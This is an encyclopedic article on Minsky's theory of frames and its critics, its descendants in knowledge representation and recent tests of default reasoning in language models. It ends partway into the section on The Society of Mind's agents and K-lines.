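# Marvin Minsky's Frames and The Society of Mind

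## The MIT robot project and the 1974 theory of frames

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American computer scientist and a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is known for two theories of how a mind works. The theory of frames, from 1974, holds that people handle ordinary situations by recalling large ready-made structures, such as one for a kind of room or one for a children's party, and adjusting the details. The society of mind theory, which he began with the mathematician Seymour Papert, holds that a mind consists of many small parts, none of them intelligent by itself. Minsky published it as *The Society of Mind* in 1986 and developed it further in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). He meant both theories as accounts of human common sense and as designs for machines, and he saw no point in separating the two aims while nobody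 had a good theory of either.

Both theories owe a lot to a robot that played with blocks.

### The robot and the micro-worlds

Toward the end of the 1960s, Minsky, Papert and their students built one of the first robots of its kind from a television camera, a mechanical hand and a computer. It was meant to look at a structure of children's building blocks and copy it. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, according to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), a history of the later theory from the MIT Media Lab.

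Seeing was the hard part of the robot project. Most earlier programs for analysing pictures worked in stages. They cleaned up the image, sharpened it, found the edges, grouped the edges into objects and named the objects. Minsky and Papert (1969) explained in *1968–1969 Progress Report* that errors in each stage carry over to the next, and that a stage often lacks the information to settle the questions that come up there. Their group scanned a scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background. The scan picked up the outer edges that a program should find, but also a highlight along the front of one cube, the reflection of another cube in its top, a crack, a shadow and a spot of dirt. To sort these out, a program needs information about lamps and paint, and about what sort of objects are likely to be on the table.

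The remedy was to let later stages rerun earlier ones. Arnold Griffith, a student at the laboratory, wrote a line-finder that often missed real lines but seldom proposed false ones. A second program then checked whether the lines made reasonable shapes, listed the places where a line was probably missing, and had the first program recheck those places with a slower, more sensitive test. Another program, by Adolfo Guzman, grouped lines and surfaces into solid bodies. It worked well except on walls of identical blocks. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, suggested leaving that weakness in place and having the program report why it was failing, so that a supervising program could call on another method. They called such a report an "excuse message", an idea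 that reappears in the theory of frames.

Minsky later wrote, in a passage Singh quotes, that "no single method ever worked well by itself." The robot could rarely make out the shape of a block by vision alone, even though a block on a table under a lamp is among the easiest things to see.

The blocks were one of the laboratory's "micro-worlds", models of small pieces of reality so simplified that almost every statement in them would be false of the real thing. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) gave the example of an engineer who begins by assuming that a machine has no friction and perfectly rigid parts. The equations then yield an absurd result, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. An experienced engineer recognises this as the sign of a resonance near that frequency and builds a slightly richer model to study it. Minsky and Papert wanted to build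 many such models and learn how to combine them. Besides blocks they chose stories for young children, because a six-year-old who follows a story already understands far more about buying, wanting, pretending and preventing than any program of the time did. In the 1970 proposal they guessed that the equivalent of less than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world.

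### Why Minsky wanted bigger pieces

Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that studies how to store knowledge, such as those million statements, so that a program can reason with it. One obvious candidate was first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. A program given the facts that the pencil is at the desk and the desk is in the house, along with a general rule about location, can prove that the pencil is in the house. Logic was attractive because it keeps the facts separate from the rules of inference, so anyone can add a fact without changing the rest.

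Minsky and Papert described how such projects usually went. The program worked fairly well with a small, carefully chosen set of facts. As the set grew, the possible deductions multiplied until the program stalled, because it had no means of selecting the deductions worth making.

Three years later, *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) argued that most theories in AI and psychology used ingredients that were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to account for common-sense thought. Minsky wanted larger chunks that combined facts with instructions for using them. Speed was a large part of his reason. People who walk into a room feel that they see all of it at once, and a mind that had to assemble the room from thousands of separate facts would seem too slow for that. Retrieving a nearly complete description of the room and correcting it would take much less work. The memo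 closes with an attack on logic.

Minsky did not present the idea as new. The memo grew for more than a year as a file on the agency's experimental computer network, where students and colleagues could read it. In it he credits the "problem spaces" of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the large structures that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were using to represent language, and Thomas Kuhn's paradigms, the shared models through which scientists look at their subject. Above all he credits the "schema" of the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people remember by rebuilding the past from organised experience. Several sections of the memo open with passages from Bartlett. In one, a commander goes into battle picturing how an earlier fight went, but within two minutes something has gone differently and the picture is useless. Bartlett says the commander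 needs to know which parts of the old fight can change without upsetting the sense of the whole, which is close to a specification for a frame. Minsky claimed novelty only for the frame-system, which links several frames together, and even then he wrote "probably".

### What a frame is

A frame is a data structure that represents a typical situation, such as visiting a familiar kind of living room or attending a child's birthday party. It also includes information on how to use the frame, what to expect next, and what to do when an expectation fails.

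The top levels of a frame are fixed and hold whatever is always true of the situation. The lower levels contain what Minsky calls terminals or slots, which hold the details. "Slot" became the usual term. Each slot can have conditions on what may go into it, such as that it must be a person or an object of sufficient value. A condition can also require a certain relation between the contents of several slots. A slot usually contains a smaller frame. For example, a room-frame has slots for walls, and a wall-frame has slots for windows, shelves and pictures.

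Each slot normally starts with a default, a value that stays until better information displaces it. Most people who hear that John kicked the ball imagine a ball of some particular size and colour, though the sentence mentions neither. According to Minsky, they are drawing on defaults, perhaps from the first ball they owned. Defaults are loosely attached to their slots, so one more word can change the picture. They let a mind act on very little information. They are also stereotypes in the ordinary sense, and Minsky warned that badly chosen ones could form "paralyzing collections of irrational biases".

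A frame-system is a set of frames that share slots, and the links between them represent actions or changes of viewpoint. For a visible object, each frame describes one view. For an event, one frame can describe the situation before it and another the situation after.

To use these frames, a program needs a matching process. Partial evidence or an expectation brings up a frame. The program then tests whether the frame is suitable, and its current goals determine which slots and conditions matter. Next it looks for information to fill any slot whose default is inadequate. If the viewer is about to move, the program switches to the neighbouring frame in the system.

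Minsky spends a good part of the memo on what should happen when the match fails, as it often does. The program can look for an excuse. A table with three visible legs may have a chair in front of the fourth, and a chair that is much too small may be a toy. If no excuse works, the program can search memory for a frame that shares as many filled slots as possible with the old one, so that it does not have to start over. Better still, the old frame may include specific advice about what should replace it.

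That advice takes the form of a similarity network, a term from Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis. Pointers connect each frame to other frames, and each pointer is labeled with a difference. Suppose the program expects a chair and finds four legs and a level surface, but no back. The pointer labeled "too few backs" leads from the chair frame to the frame for a table or a bench. The network can grow in ordinary use, because every failed match yields a difference that may be worth recording.

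Such a network, with N frames and K kinds of difference, could have K × N² pointers, and for ten million frames N² is a hundred trillion. Minsky did not expect size to be a problem, because most pairs of frames are too unlike for a sensible program to compare, and a human lifetime has too few seconds to fill the memory anyway. He expected a shortage of pointers instead, since the one a person needs today may depend on a comparison they never had occasion to make. He based his partial solution on road maps. Houses share streets, towns share main routes, and travellers go through the big cities, so there is no need for a road between every two houses. In the same way, some frames, such as that of a very ordinary chair, would become "capitols" through which the program could reach the odder ones.

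### Walking around a cube

Minsky's first worked example is a cube with two side faces in view, A on the left and B on the right, each with some decoration. When the viewer moves to the right, A disappears, B becomes the left-hand face, and a new face, C, appears on the right. A program that analysed the new view from scratch would lose its information about A and have to analyse B again as well as C.

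With a frame-system, the program has one frame for each view, and the link between the two frames represents the move to the right. The program can therefore put its existing description of B in the left-face slot of the second frame and keep A in an extra slot marked invisible, so it only has to analyze C. If the viewer steps back to the left, the program needs no visual analysis. It returns to the first frame, where A and B are still in place, and puts C in an invisible slot there. A shared slot corresponds to the same physical face in every view, so whatever the program has recorded about that face remains available when the view changes.

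The slot for C can hold information before anyone has seen C. In the memo's version, it includes the expectations that the face should appear right of centre, share an edge with B and have the same background colour as B. It also includes instructions to consider moving further right if C is not visible, and to try the frame for a box lying on its side if nothing fits. Minsky had found this combination of facts and instructions missing from the logicians' lists.

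The cube is an easy case for the theory, though. When a viewer circles a single cube, whole faces appear and disappear, and nothing partly hides anything else, as furniture in a room constantly does. A single movement also has different effects in different parts of a room. When a viewer walks forward close to the left wall, the things on that wall sweep past while the front wall only gets nearer. So the program cannot just pass the instruction "move right" from the room-frame down to everything inside it, which Minsky calls "a serious bug". He also doesn't know how many views a more complicated object would need, and writes that "it all depends".

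### Jane, Jack and the kite

Minsky took his language example from the 1972 thesis of Eugene Charniak, a student at the laboratory who was trying to get programs to understand stories from elementary school readers. In the version Minsky discusses, Jack has invited Jane to his birthday party, and she wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound.

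Young readers see at once that Jane wants to buy Jack a present and has no money, though the words "present" and "money" never appear in the story. Charniak set up "demons", bits of program that wait for a certain kind of event and then add a plausible inference. A demon for piggy banks, for instance, would infer that a silent one is empty. Minsky asked instead what larger structure the reader must already have in mind.

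His answer is a birthday-party frame. A dictionary would define the occasion as a gathering to celebrate a birthday, which leaves out everything a child knows about it. The frame has slots for dress, games, decorations and food, and most of them come with defaults: Sunday best, pin the tail on the donkey, balloons, cake and ice cream. Then Minsky makes what he calls a somewhat radical proposal. The slots of a frame *are* the questions that usually arise in the situation. Someone invited to a party has to get a present, so the frame contains questions such as these:

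- Will the host like it?
- Where can I buy it?
- Where will I get the money?
- What should I wear?

Jane's wondering whether Jack would like a kite matches the question of whether the host will like the present, so the kite fills the slot for the present. The piggy bank has its own frame, which includes the facts that such banks are for saving money and getting it out again, and that shaking is one way to get it out. This matches the question about money. As for the silence, a reader could work out from general principles that a hard container that makes no noise when shaken is empty, and many people Minsky asked thought they did this. He disagreed because he thought readers would be slower and make more mistakes if they had to reason it out. He supposed that every child simply remembers what a silent piggy bank means, but he offered no experiment to test this.

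The present is the only important item in the party frame without a default. It must please the host, and somebody must buy and wrap it, but no usual present fills the slot until a specific one is mentioned. Minsky treats this as an advantage, because a gap in an otherwise complete frame draws the reader's attention and prepares them for a story about choosing a present. This is hard to reconcile with his conjecture elsewhere in the memo that people never store a frame with an unfilled slot.

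In Charniak's story, a friend tells Jane that Jack already has a kite and that he will make her "take it back". A rule that a pronoun refers to the most recently mentioned suitable thing would wrongly have Jane returning Jack's old kite to a shop. Minsky's solution is to match the whole phrase "take it back", rather than "it" alone, to a slot in a frame for buying a present. The thing in that slot has to be the same as the present, which is the new kite. A separate small frame for the idiom adds that the thing returned was bought recently, that it goes back to where it was bought, and that the buyer needs the sales slip. If all goes well, the old kite never becomes a candidate. If the frame in use has no slot for taking things back, the program looks for one that does and carries over as many of its earlier assignments as it can.

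This neatly shows what a bigger unit can do, but the program finds the right kite without representing why Jack would send it back. Charniak's version did give a reason, that Jack would not like the present. Minsky remarks that even this is too simple, since Jack might be quite happy with two kites but probably realises that he will get only one present from Jane and would rather have something else.

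### What the memo left out

In an early paragraph of the memo, headed "Apology!", Minsky admits that he often proposes a structure without describing the process that would use it, and that he talks about attaching values to slots "as though it were obvious" how to do so, when it is not. Elsewhere he says that he is only "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory". The memo does not explain where the questions in a frame come from. It also gives little account of how a mind builds a new frame when none of the old ones will do, beyond patching together two or more of them and fixing the faults as they appear.

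Minsky gave several pages on how to control the whole process over to a student, Scott Fahlman, whose plan he thought substantially better than his own. Fahlman would have each frame list the features to check, how much each matters and how much effort it takes to check. A mismatch could be trivial, serious or fatal. A purple cow could still be accepted as a cow if somebody might have painted it. The program would keep a running score and accept the frame once the score was high enough. The required score would vary, since a glance is enough to confirm that one's desk is still in the office, while an apparent unicorn calls for close inspection.

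### Dreyfus's objection

Fahlman's plan checks a frame that the program has already picked. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a persistent critic of AI, thought the approach would fail at the picking. A birthday-party frame specifies which facts matter at a birthday party. But the program must first recognise that it is dealing with a birthday party, and to do that it must already know which of the countless facts in front of it are relevant. If it uses another frame to find those facts, it needs a way to choose that frame too. Dreyfus described the result as "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts," in a remark that appears in Physics World's *why artifical intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*.

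Minsky's replacement network is a fair answer to the regress taken literally. The program can begin with a poor guess, run into a mismatch, and follow the pointer labeled with that mismatch to a better frame. It does not need another frame to supervise this step. The program also usually has some basis for its first guess. Minsky points out that before people open a door, they generally know that there is a room behind it, and often which room, so the last frame supplies a candidate for the next.

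The network does less well if the objection is about relevance. It works only when a mismatch appears, and a wrong frame that happens to accept everything will never produce one. When an object differs from the expected chair in its back, colour and size, the program must also choose which difference to report. Minsky makes this choice depend on the program's current goals but does not explain how they determine which difference matters. Excuses for mismatches raise the same difficulty. A tiny chair may be a toy, or "chair" may have been a bad guess, depending on whether children are playing nearby. Minsky expects the larger frame around the chair to supply such knowledge, which requires that the larger frame be right.

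Many years later, Dreyfus (1998) returned to the kite in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, asking where a program should keep the rule that people who have one of a thing do not want a second. The rule does not belong especially to birthday parties, household objects or gifts. It is also not always true. It fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, since some people have too many marbles. Minsky could correctly reply that his program needs no such rule to work out which kite goes back to the shop, but it would need that rule or something like it to understand why the kite goes back.

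Minsky moved partway toward Dreyfus's position on his own. He wrote that finding a useful memory is as much of a problem as any other puzzle, and that people must do it largely with what they have learned about how their own knowledge is organised. The memo does not test whether a program could acquire enough of this knowledge about its own knowledge. Charniak's thesis came closest to a trial on stories, but Minsky described it as "basically a study rather than a debugged system".

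## What became of frames, from 1975 to today

Minsky ended the 1974 memo by arguing that logic was the wrong foundation for common sense. He gives the example of telling a logical system not to cross the road if a car is coming. The system cannot require proof that no car is coming, because there will seldom be one. A racing car might whip around the corner. If the system's knowledge includes a physics book's statement that intense fields disturb light, it might even have to rule out a mad scientist's invisible car. People cross without such proof, after looking both ways and seeing no car.

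PLANNER, a programming language from the MIT laboratory, could imitate this by making a limited attempt to prove that a car *was* coming and going ahead if the attempt failed. First-order logic does not allow that step, because it is monotonic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition: if a conclusion φ follows from a set of sentences Γ, then φ also follows from Γ together with any further sentences Δ. A new axiom can therefore add conclusions but never remove one. Adding axioms about relevance doesn't help, because the system still derives everything it did before, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

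Minsky's other example is nearness. If A is near B and B is near C, one can reasonably conclude that A is near C, but a system that applies this rule freely will conclude that everything is near everything else. Minsky wanted to tell the system to stop after about three steps unless it had a good reason to continue. Because logic separates facts from rules, it has no place for such advice.

Minsky was right that first-order logic is monotonic. It was less clear whether frames solved the problem, because he did not explain in the memo how long a program should look for cars before crossing a road.

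### KRL and GUS

Programmers started building frame languages before anybody had settled this. In 1977 Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd published KRL (Knowledge Representation Language). According to the abstract in HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, they expected the next generation of intelligent programs to work from data and goals at the same time. KRL therefore ran many processes from an agenda ordered by priority. The user supplied the strategies for allocating computing time, and could supply procedures for building, comparing and retrieving memory structures. Minsky's memo had left roughly these parts unspecified.

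Bobrow, Winograd and four colleagues published GUS in the same year. It was a much more modest program that acted as a travel agent, but it had far more influence. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how such systems work. A frame for booking a flight has slots for the two cities, the date and the time. Each slot accepts one type of value and comes with a question, such as "Where are you going?" A customer who asks for morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday fills four slots in one sentence. The program asks about any slot that is still empty, then searches a database and reports the result. Minsky had proposed that the slots of a frame are the questions that usually arise in a situation, and the slots in GUS corresponded to questions it could ask the customer.

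By around 2010 phone assistants such as Apple's Siri were using this design. It avoids Dreyfus's regress of frames mainly because it uses only a small set of them. A designer writes the frames in advance, and the program only has to identify whether a request is about flights, alarms or the calendar, which it can learn to do from labelled examples. The simple versions also leave out most of what interested Minsky. A flight-booking frame contains nothing about what happens at an airport, and if it is the wrong frame, it includes no information about which frame would be better.

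### Hayes translates a house

Patrick Hayes, a British AI researcher and a defender of logic, asked in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) what a frame actually means. His example was a frame for a house, with slots for its kitchen, its bathroom and so on. To translate it into first-order logic, one turns the frame into a predicate and each slot into a relation between two things. With only two slots, it looks like this:

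∀x [House(x) → (∃y Kitchen(x, y) ∧ ∃z Bathroom(x, z))]

In words, every house x has some y that is its kitchen and some z that is its bathroom. The frame for one house is a list of facts about it, such as Kitchen(h, k). A condition on a slot, such as that a kitchen must be a room, adds a clause. If the program also uses the frame to recognise houses, the implication must hold in both directions, so that anything with the right parts counts as a house.

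Translation into first-order logic can be clumsy. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, calculate that the sentence "There are a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way Galaxy" would need on the order of 10²² clauses, because the formula has to state, for every pair of stars, that the two are different. This is a problem with the notation, though, and doesn't answer Hayes's question about content.

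Defaults are harder to translate into first-order logic. Hayes used the example of a car owner who assumes the car works until they find a flat tyre. "All cars work" is false, so it cannot be the translation. "All cars work unless they have a flat tyre" is better, but it omits other faults, such as a dead battery or an empty tank. Even with a complete list, the owner would have to prove that the car had none of these faults before concluding that it works. A default lets the owner reach that conclusion *because* they know of no fault, and ordinary first-order sentences about cars do not describe what anybody knows about them. Hayes concluded that a system with defaults needs some way to refer to the state of its own knowledge.

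Apart from that, he concluded that frames added no expressive power, because one could already state in logic anything one could state with a frame. He did think they suggested a useful way to organise a large memory, so that a program could find related facts together. Much of Minsky's case for frames had rested on speed, which a better-organised memory helps with, so this criticism weakens his case less than it might seem to. But anyone claiming more for frames had to point to the defaults or the procedures.

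Many readers found the memo vague, but this did not trouble Minsky. In *The Frame Idea*, a short passage in *The Society of Mind* (1986), he writes that the memo's explanations had been at just the right level of detail. People would have ignored anything vaguer, and other scientists might have "tested" a more precise version and found it inadequate, "instead of contributing their own ideas". This is a plausible account of what happened, since KRL, GUS and many other systems did fill in the details differently, but it is an odd defence of a scientific theory. Minsky was also surprised that the frame caught on while hardly anyone took up the frame-system, which he had thought more important. He later rebuilt both from the simple agents of his second theory.

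### Making defaults precise

Meanwhile, programmers had found a simple way to handle defaults. They arranged types in a hierarchy, and a program that needed a value searched upward and stopped at the first one it found. Levesque and Brachman give the example of elephants, which are grey by default. If the albino elephant has its own entry for colour, the program finds that entry first and stops before it reaches grey. They also complain that writing such a program is much easier than justifying its conclusions by explaining what the stored structures mean.

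Supplying that justification was the job of nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Raymond Reiter, a Canadian computer scientist, published one of the best-known versions in 1980. He added a new kind of inference rule to first-order logic. For Hayes's car, it would be:

Car(x) : M Works(x) / Works(x)

Reiter wrote such rules as fractions, with the conclusion below the line. The M stands for "it is consistent to assume". So if x is a car and nothing known contradicts its working, the system may conclude that x works.

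Suppose a system contains the facts that c is a car and that no car with a flat tyre works. It has no information about c's tyres, so Works(c) is consistent with its facts, and the rule lets it conclude Works(c) without proving that the tyres are sound. If somebody then adds FlatTyre(c), ordinary logic proves that c does not work. The assumption is no longer consistent, so the rule no longer applies and the conclusion Works(c) disappears, although nobody has deleted an axiom. This is one way to represent "usually", which Minsky had asked for.

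Defaults can also conflict. In a standard puzzle that Kirkpatrick and Sterken include in their tests, Quakers are pacifists by default, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A program that searches up a hierarchy gives whichever answer it reaches first. Reiter's logic yields two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and does not determine which to accept.

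In Reiter's solution, a system can apply a default only after checking that the assumption is consistent with the rest of its knowledge base, and no general procedure can always decide this for first-order logic. Minsky wanted defaults partly to make thinking faster, but Levesque and Brachman noted the paradox that, in the best formal accounts, reasoning with defaults is even harder than reasoning without them.

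### The price of one more operator

Levesque and Brachman later showed that reasoning with frames could take a lot of computation even without defaults. They gave the example of a robot that has to find out whether it is raining before it goes outside. A mathematician can leave a theorem-proving program running on an open problem for months, but the robot needs an answer right away. A designer can guarantee a prompt answer by restricting what the system can represent.

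A database is the extreme case. Suppose it lists two courses in the computer science department. A logical system given the same entries cannot infer how many courses there are, because the two names might refer to one course and others might be unlisted. The database can count the entries and return "two" because it treats different names as different things and the list as complete. For the same reason, it cannot represent that a course belongs to *either* mathematics *or* history.

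Frame languages lie somewhere between databases and full logic. Levesque and Brachman compared two of them, FL⁻ and FL. In FL⁻ one builds descriptions with three operators:

- (AND person doctor) describes any person who is a doctor.
- (ALL friend doctor) describes anything whose friends are all doctors.
- (SOME friend) describes anything that has at least one friend.

FL adds one more operator, RESTR, which narrows a relation. (RESTR friend male) stands for the relation of having someone as a male friend, so (ALL (RESTR friend male) doctor) describes anything whose male friends are all doctors.

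In both languages, the task is to decide whether one description subsumes another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first. For example, "person" subsumes "person whose friends are all doctors". A program needs to decide this to place a new frame correctly among the existing ones.

For FL⁻ the task is easy. The program removes nested ANDs and merges all conditions on the same relation. It then checks that each part of the more general description has a match in the more specific one. The running time grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions.

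With RESTR, checking part by part no longer works. If someone has a male friend, and all their male friends are doctors, then they have a friend who is a doctor. Neither half of the description implies this alone. Levesque and Brachman used interactions of this kind to translate any two sentences of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), once put in a standard form, into two FL descriptions. One sentence implies the other exactly when one description subsumes the other. Subsumption in FL is therefore co-NP-hard. A fast method for it would also be a fast method for propositional logic, and theorists strongly believe that no such method exists.

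This result concerns the worst case, and a program might do well on the descriptions people actually write. Levesque and Brachman accepted this but replied that nobody could characterise an average case, so a designer could not promise the robot anything. In the earlier quarrel, their result counts against Hayes, because calling a frame language "merely" a part of logic ignores that a well-chosen part may be usable where the whole is not. It also counts against the enthusiasts for frames, because putting knowledge in frames does not make reasoning fast unless somebody also limits what the frames can express.

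### Description logics, OWL and Cyc

Over the next decades, researchers worked out how the operators a language allows affect the difficulty of subsumption. The languages they studied became known as description logics, and FL⁻ is an early example. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted a standard based on them, the Web Ontology Language (OWL), for publishing ontologies. An ontology in this sense is a vocabulary whose definitions programs can reason about.

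OWL 2, the 2009 revision, includes several restricted versions for people who need guaranteed speed. One of them, OWL 2 EL, does the opposite of FL⁻ by dropping the ALL operator and allowing SOME to specify a type, as in "has some friend who is a doctor". It suits very large vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with hundreds of thousands of concepts. OWL is still used most in medicine and biology.

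OWL is the most successful descendant of the frame, but it has no defaults. It is monotonic, which means that adding a statement never cancels an earlier conclusion. If an author states that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, it follows in OWL that there can be no penguins.

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Cyc began with frames and moved to a richer logical language in which most statements hold by default. It also divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, which closely resemble Minsky and Papert's micro-worlds. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held millions of statements, more than Minsky and Papert had guessed would be needed. It had found some commercial uses but had not become the general intelligence Lenat hoped for.

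In 2026 researchers also use the older default logics to test language models. *ABD* (2026) tests eleven frontier models on small artificial worlds in which some objects break a default rule. Each model must write a logical rule that picks out the exceptions, and a program checks the answer. The stronger models produce valid rules so regularly that validity alone no longer separates them. However, this is a formal exercise in which the models are given the default, whereas Minsky asked about defaults that nobody states.

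### Defaults that nobody wrote down

Language models learn from text without being given a birthday-party frame, but they can produce something like one on request. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) used a standard sequence of events for an average person's daily routine. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for such a sequence ten times, grouped descriptions of the same event, and kept the most common order. They called the results "schema events", using Bartlett's word. They used the sequence as a standard for measuring other things, so the study does not test whether the model was right about an average day.

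Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, compared models with people. For example, people read that Anahita thanks her boss, then rate how likely it is that someone who thanks their boss means it, and how likely it is that they are in tears. The collection has 2,354 situations, each with one follow-up intended as typical and one as atypical, and three people rated every follow-up. Chi and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and method for agreement with the human majority, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored above 0.4 for both kinds of follow-up, with 0.43 for the typical ones and 0.51 for the atypical ones.

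Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly lack this knowledge, which seems too strong. GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups, with corrections by hand. People rated the typical follow-up as more likely than the atypical one in 80% of the generated situations, but they called the typical one likely *and* the atypical one unlikely in only 36%. So people often agreed with the test's labels about which event was more typical but not about where "likely" begins, and a majority of three raters is an unreliable standard for that. The other four model families were open models, most of them older than GPT-5.4, and they lower the overall results.

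Minsky described a mind that has defaults and can also give them up. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested how 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, handle defaults and exceptions, using questions about general statements such as "Birds fly". The best, Claude 3 Opus, answered 96.5% correctly on the uncontroversial patterns. The models did about as well with invented kinds of animal, so they were not just recalling facts about birds. But many seem to have read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly". On the simplest pattern, the models were right about 80% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was reasonable, but only 25% of the time when asked whether it followed with certainty, which it did not.

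Newer models also have trouble abandoning default conclusions. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models a set of default rules about made-up things and then revealed further facts one at a time. A formal theory of inheritance from 1990 supplied the correct answer at each step. Nearly all the models were more accurate when a new fact supported their current conclusion than when it defeated it. Several correctly reported that a fact weakened the conclusion but still kept it. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 97% of the easy questions about branching hierarchies, but only 55% of the hard ones about whether a conclusion still held in a chain of defaults. The made-up words make this a clean test of revision, but they also remove the everyday knowledge that might help a model identify an exception.

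*BrainBench* (2026) tests models that have that knowledge, and some of the problem remains. Its puzzles include errands to nearby places, such as a car wash. Walking is usually sensible when the destination is close, but a car wash requires bringing the car. Models averaged 40% on puzzles with a hidden physical constraint of this kind. They had the information that a car must be present at a car wash but failed to use it, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by the problem of relevance. The puzzles are designed to mislead, so the figure does not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. A hand-built frame for a car wash would have a slot for the car and a condition that the car be there, but only if someone had thought to include them.

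## The Society of Mind and its reviewers, 1972 to 1991

The 1974 memo described frames at length but gave little account of the processes that would choose, fill and repair them. Minsky and Papert had been discussing such processes since the early 1970s. They wanted to explain them without putting a small intelligent operator inside the machine, because they would then have to explain the operator too.

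The usual view of the mind in AI at the time was closer to a single operator. Singh quotes Allen Newell's 1962 recommendation that a problem solver should be a single personality, wandering over its goals as an explorer wanders over the countryside. Minsky and Papert had come to doubt this after their experience with the block-copying robot. In the mid-1970s they tried to write a book together. In their draft, already substantial by 1976, they call the mind a community of "agents" and ask the reader to imagine "sub-persons" who really hold the conversations that people seem to have with themselves. Some sub-persons carry useful knowledge or warnings, and some forbid others to think certain thoughts.

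Minsky and Papert abandoned the book because the ideas were "not mature enough". Papert turned to theories of education that built on the same work, and Minsky continued alone, publishing parts of the theory in papers during the late 1970s. The finished book has a copyright date of 1986 and went on sale on 30 January 1987. The Academy of Achievement counts 270 connected one-page ideas in it. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) apologises for not putting them in order and attributes the disorder to the mind, whose power he thinks comes largely from the messy ways its parts connect.

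Minsky no longer uses the sub-persons in the book. In its *Glossary and Bibliography*, he uses the word "community" only for groups of people, because he does not want to suggest that a mind resembles one. He also calls the idea of a little person inside the head unproductive and paradoxical.

### Builder

Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers by switching on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. Get needs Move and Grasp, and Put needs Move and Release. The hierarchy continues down to the agents that work the muscles.

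Whenever an agent does something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a man hidden inside. Minsky uses the word "agency" for a group of agents considered by what they accomplish together. Builder can make a tower only as an agency, because the Builder agent alone is just a few switches that turn other agents on and off.

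Builder's knowledge is in the connections between its agents, so nobody could predict what it does from a list of those agents without knowing which of them work for which. Minsky compares this to a box that holds a mouse. Six boards nailed together confine the mouse because they block every direction, though no single board could confine it.

The child is harder to explain than the box. Find must not choose a block that is already holding up the tower, so it has to take account of what the child is trying to do. Minsky says this requires theories of what understanding is and of how a machine could have a goal. The agents also do not stay in a neat hierarchy, because See and Move can each work for the other. See may need Move to push a block aside so that it can tell what is behind it, while Move needs See to keep the arm from hitting something. This requires some temporary memory, so that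 an agent can start a second job and still return to the first.

### K-lines

A child who has built one good tower should find the next one easier. Minsky explains this with the K-line, short for "knowledge-line", an agent that attaches to whichever agents are active when someone solves a problem or has a good idea. Later, activating the K-line reactivates those agents.

Kenneth Haase, a student at the MIT laboratory, suggested the analogy that Minsky uses in *8.1 K-Lines*. Someone about to repair a bicycle first smears their hands with red paint. Every tool they use ends up with red marks, so next time they can take out all the red tools at the start. If they use other colours for other jobs, one tool may carry several colours. But a wrench they tried and found too small will also be red, and Minsky admits that K-lines need a cleverer policy about what to mark. Singh counts the marking of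 failed attempts as a benefit, because a K-line that preserves false starts as well as the solution also preserves what the person learned from them.

A K-line restores what Minsky (1979), in *K-Lines*, calls a "partial mental state". It affects only some of the agents, while the others continue what they were doing. *8.2 Re-Membering* explains that the agents from the old problem join those already working on the new one, and with luck the two sets cooperate. A child building a bridge could therefore reactivate the agents that once built a tower without losing track of the bridge.

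Bringing back everything would not help, because the blocks may be a different colour today and some may be missing. In *8.5 Level-Bands*, Minsky proposes that a K-line attaches firmly to agents at one level of detail and more weakly to those above and below it. For the tower, it might attach firmly to the agents that find and place blocks, and weakly to those that represent the blocks' colour. Weak attachments can also serve as defaults, which gives Minsky a mechanism for the loose attachment he had only asserted in 1974.

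The number of attachments could get very large if every new K-line had to connect to every active agent. In *8.8 Societies of Memories*, Minsky therefore suggests that a new K-line can connect to older K-lines that were recently active. The memory of yesterday's tower would then depend on older memories of blocks and towers.

### Frames made of agents

Minsky could rebuild frames from these parts. One part is the polyneme, an agent that has learned to arouse different activity in several agencies at once. In Singh's example, the polyneme for an apple brings up a colour in one agency, a shape in another and a taste in a third. Another part is the pronome, which has a small temporary memory and corresponds to a role, such as the person who acts or the place where an action ends.

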